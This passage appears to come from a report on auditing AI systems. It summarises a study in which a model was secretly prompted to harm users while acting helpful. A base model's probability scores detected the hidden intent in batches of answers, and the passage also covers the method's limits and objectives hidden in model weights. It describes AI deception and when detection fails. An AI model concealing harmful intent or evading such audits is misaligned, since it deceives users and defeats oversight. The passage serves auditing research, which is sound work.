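It is much easier to find a hidden instruction by reading the system prompt than by inferring it from the model's answers, but inference may still be possible when the operator won't disclose the prompt. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) gave a model a system prompt about a secret desire to harm the user, but told it to act helpful, harmless and honest. He collected its answers to everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change, and removed any that looked suspicious.

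A base model, which has had only pretraining, then scored the remaining answers. For each one, it calculated how probable the text would be after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description:

score = log *P*(answer | harmful description) − log *P*(answer | neutral description)

One answer gives little information, so Amram added up the scores in batches of 30 answers. When he compared a batch from the model with the secret prompt to one from the same model without it, the secret-prompt batch had the higher total 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When he instead asked GPT-4.1 to judge which prompt had produced the answers, the equivalent figure was 48%.

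This method needs only answers from the suspect product, so an outsider could use it on the news chatbot. The auditor would describe one assistant that secretly protects the chemical company and another that doesn't, then check which description makes the chatbot's answers more probable. But Amram mostly compared prompts that differed in one simple respect, on small models. The publisher's routine instructions about tone and format could easily affect the score more than the suspected instruction does. The signal can also disappear. When Amram told models with a preference for owls or eagles not to mention their animal, the base model could no longer tell their written answers apart.

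Disclosing the system prompt wouldn't reveal an objective in the model's weights. In the *AuditBench* audits, the models' standard system prompt contained only a fictional name and developer, so an auditor who read it would have found nothing wrong with any of the 56 models.
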